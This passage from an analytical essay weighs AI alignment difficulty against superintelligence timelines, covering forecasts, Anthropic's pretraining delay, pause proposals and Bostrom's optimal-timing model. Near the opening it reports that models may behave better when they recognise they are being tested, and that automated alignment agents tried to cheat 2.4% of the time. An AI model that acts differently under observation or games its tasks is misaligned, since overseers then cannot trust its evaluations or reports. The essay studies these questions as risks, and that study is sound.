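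The two explanations have opposite implications for m. If training caused the improvement, developers fixed most of a serious problem within months, and alignment may be one of the easier rows in the table. If test recognition caused it, developers have mainly learned how the models behave when they seem to be under observation, and have damaged their best way of measuring progress, a problem that would get worse with smarter models.

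The most encouraging result comes from automated research. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Four Signals' headline, *Anthropic's Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026), slightly overstates the result, since the agents reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. Four Signals also reports that the agents tried to cheat 2.4% of the time.

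If this kind of work scales up, alignment research could speed up along with everything else. But the hard part of alignment may not be measurable. Each of the ten failures came with a score that the agents could try to improve. A plan for keeping a superintelligence under control has no obvious score, and in METR's November tests AI was weaker at research that needs judgement.

Machine-learning researchers are divided too. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 54% of respondents called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Yet they didn't generally think that working on alignment now was more valuable than working on other problems. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question,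 put the chance at 10% or more.

These answers are probably a poor guide to the value of m. The same survey put HLMI 24 years away. If unsolved alignment always led to disaster, and nothing else did, a 5% risk after 24 years would mean an average solving time of about eight years, close to the point where the date matters most. Anyone who then revised their HLMI forecast to four years away should raise the risk to about 60%, and few respondents would probably go that far. They seem to think that most ways of failing to solve alignment are survivable, or that the work will get done when it becomes urgent.

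*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) connects these disagreements to opinions about Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes that the company looks good to people who think the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods, which mainly require care and good execution. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

### What the date still decides

Before ChatGPT, people who expected very advanced AI within ten or twenty years wanted to start working on AI safety, while those who expected it much later thought that was a waste of time. Toner (2025) argues in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that this debate is largely over, because even traditional sceptics now often give dates within about twenty years. Those dates are soon enough to justify technical and policy work today.

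The range of forecasts has moved so far that Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses 2045, Ege Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work, as an example of a long timeline.

So the date still affects how to prepare, though it no longer determines whether to. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2032, too late if superintelligence arrives in 2028 but in plenty of time if it arrives in 2045. The same is true of a law that takes three years to pass and two to enforce. If superintelligence were a year away, the sensible research would be whatever makes the next few models easier to monitor. Researchers with twenty years could try to understand neural networks from the ground up, which might be the only approach that works if alignment is very hard.

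Since nobody knows the date, people also have to decide which possible futures to plan for. A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* thinks most people should focus on early dates, because those futures are more dangerous, fewer people are preparing for them, and it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like this one. The model partly supports this. At m = 10, an extra year adds about six percentage points to the chance of success if superintelligence comes in 2030, but only about one and a half if it comes in 2045. If the problem takes 200 years, though, the extra year adds about half a point in either case.

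The philosopher Toby Ord argues for a broader range of plans. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a podcast interview from July, he puts transformative AI about a decade away and says a common mistake is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. The interview predates METR's November findings about Anthropic, which led many forecasters to move their dates earlier. His warning would apply equally to someone who drops every long-term project because of the new forecasts.

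A later date could even be more dangerous, because chips accumulate in the meantime. If human-level AI arrives when computing power is scarce, each further step has to wait for more hardware, and people have time to find the faults in weaker systems. If it arrives after a long build-up of chips, developers can run far more of it at once. At the seven-month doubling time that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a two-year pause that didn't affect chip production would end with about eleven times as much computing power. Supporters of a pause reply that a proper one would also restrict chips and research. That seems right, but such a pause would be much harder to arrange, and it wouldn't help if human-level AI came late for some other reason.

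### Slowing down on purpose

The comparison with aliens has one serious flaw, which is that AI, unlike the aliens, arrives when people build it. By November 2026, companies and forecasters were discussing the date as something they could choose, within limits.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September and published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30 (Amodei, 2026). He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects the image of rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He wants development to go slowly enough to be safe, but he considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first.

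Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The model gives some idea of how optimistic it is. Getting the chance of failure down to 5% takes three times as long as the average solving time. For superintelligence at the end of 2030, m would have to be about 16 months. For superintelligence at the end of 2027, it would have to be about four months. (Amodei might fairly object that he isn't thinking of a single problem with a single solution.)

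Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its finished files. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, in a passage of the essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

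Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how far this and two related measures would push back the milestones in the AI Futures Model:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research, which Anthropic will try | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
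| Wait 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

In the model, the six-week training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei can still be right that six weeks is a lot to give up commercially, because a company can lose much of its lead over a rival without moving the date of superintelligence by more than a few days.

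With m set to ten years, two or three more days raise the chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Judging Anthropic's decision on that alone would be unfair, though, because its stated purpose was to raise the standard of safety. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If such a shift doubled the speed of safety research, it would help as much as doubling the time available, which is more than a six-week delay could do.

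Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, so he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so the delay would probably have to be international. Lifland favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. In July his group had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

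These are the same people who forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and their argument for a pause depends on both the date and the difficulty of alignment. With m at ten years, moving superintelligence from the end of 2027 to the end of 2040 would raise the chance of success from about 10% to 75%. If alignment took only a few months, or superintelligence wasn't coming until 2050 anyway, there would be much less reason to pause.

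Opponents also worry that enforcing a long pause would require controls that could push the world towards totalitarianism. Supporters answer that governments already restrict nuclear material and chemical weapons without that result, and that large data centres are hard to hide. The comparison works better for data centres than for algorithms, which researchers can improve with much less equipment.

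OpenAI proposed a different kind of restraint on the day Amodei published his essay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

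If such a system worked, the race in the model would disappear, since superintelligence couldn't arrive before safety, however long safety took. The system would need a good measure of capability and a good test of safety, and both are in doubt. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Kaplan objected that this would be easy to game and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, whose effects the measure doesn't capture. On safety, Anthropic's evidence about existing models wasn't enough for Jurkovic and colleagues to confidently rule out misalignment.

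### How long it would be worth waiting

If people can choose the date, they also need some idea of when to stop waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

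His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and about 1,400 if it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence only raised the remaining 40 years to 60, launching would increase life expectancy only for x below about 33%.

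Waiting is worthwhile, roughly, as long as another year of safety research raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the share of people who die that year, which is 2.5% on Bostrom's assumptions. He finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short if safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon becomes small, and also if safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when progress is moderate to slow. If the risk is extreme and nothing reduces it, never launching is the best choice in his model.

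Applying his life expectancies to the exponential model above gives longer waits, because that model assumes that a launch today would certainly fail:

| Average time to solve alignment | Best wait | Chance of success by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | About 4 years | 98% |
| 10 years | About 16 years | 81% |
| 200 years | About 42 years | 19% |

By coincidence, the best launch date in the middle row is 2043. The bottom row is more disturbing because its best option is to go ahead despite an 81% chance of killing everyone. The calculation counts only people alive today, most of whom would be dead after 42 years anyway.

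Bostrom thinks the best strategy is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, since a badly run pause could do more harm than good. This makes sense if safety researchers learn most from systems close to the dangerous ones. The strategy also assumes that a company or government could stop at exactly that point, when it has a finished system and competitors are close behind. Lifland's plan to pause now doesn't require as much self-control later, but it gives researchers only weaker systems to study.

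The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper accelerationist, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A more specific problem is that Bostrom's first calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people while the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Most people would surely refuse the second deal, which suggests that they care about more than average life expectancy.

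In a forum post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he had also planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk, but left this for future work that "might never get done". His earlier work suggests that such an analysis would favour a longer delay. In 2003 he showed that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile as long as it makes human extinction less likely.
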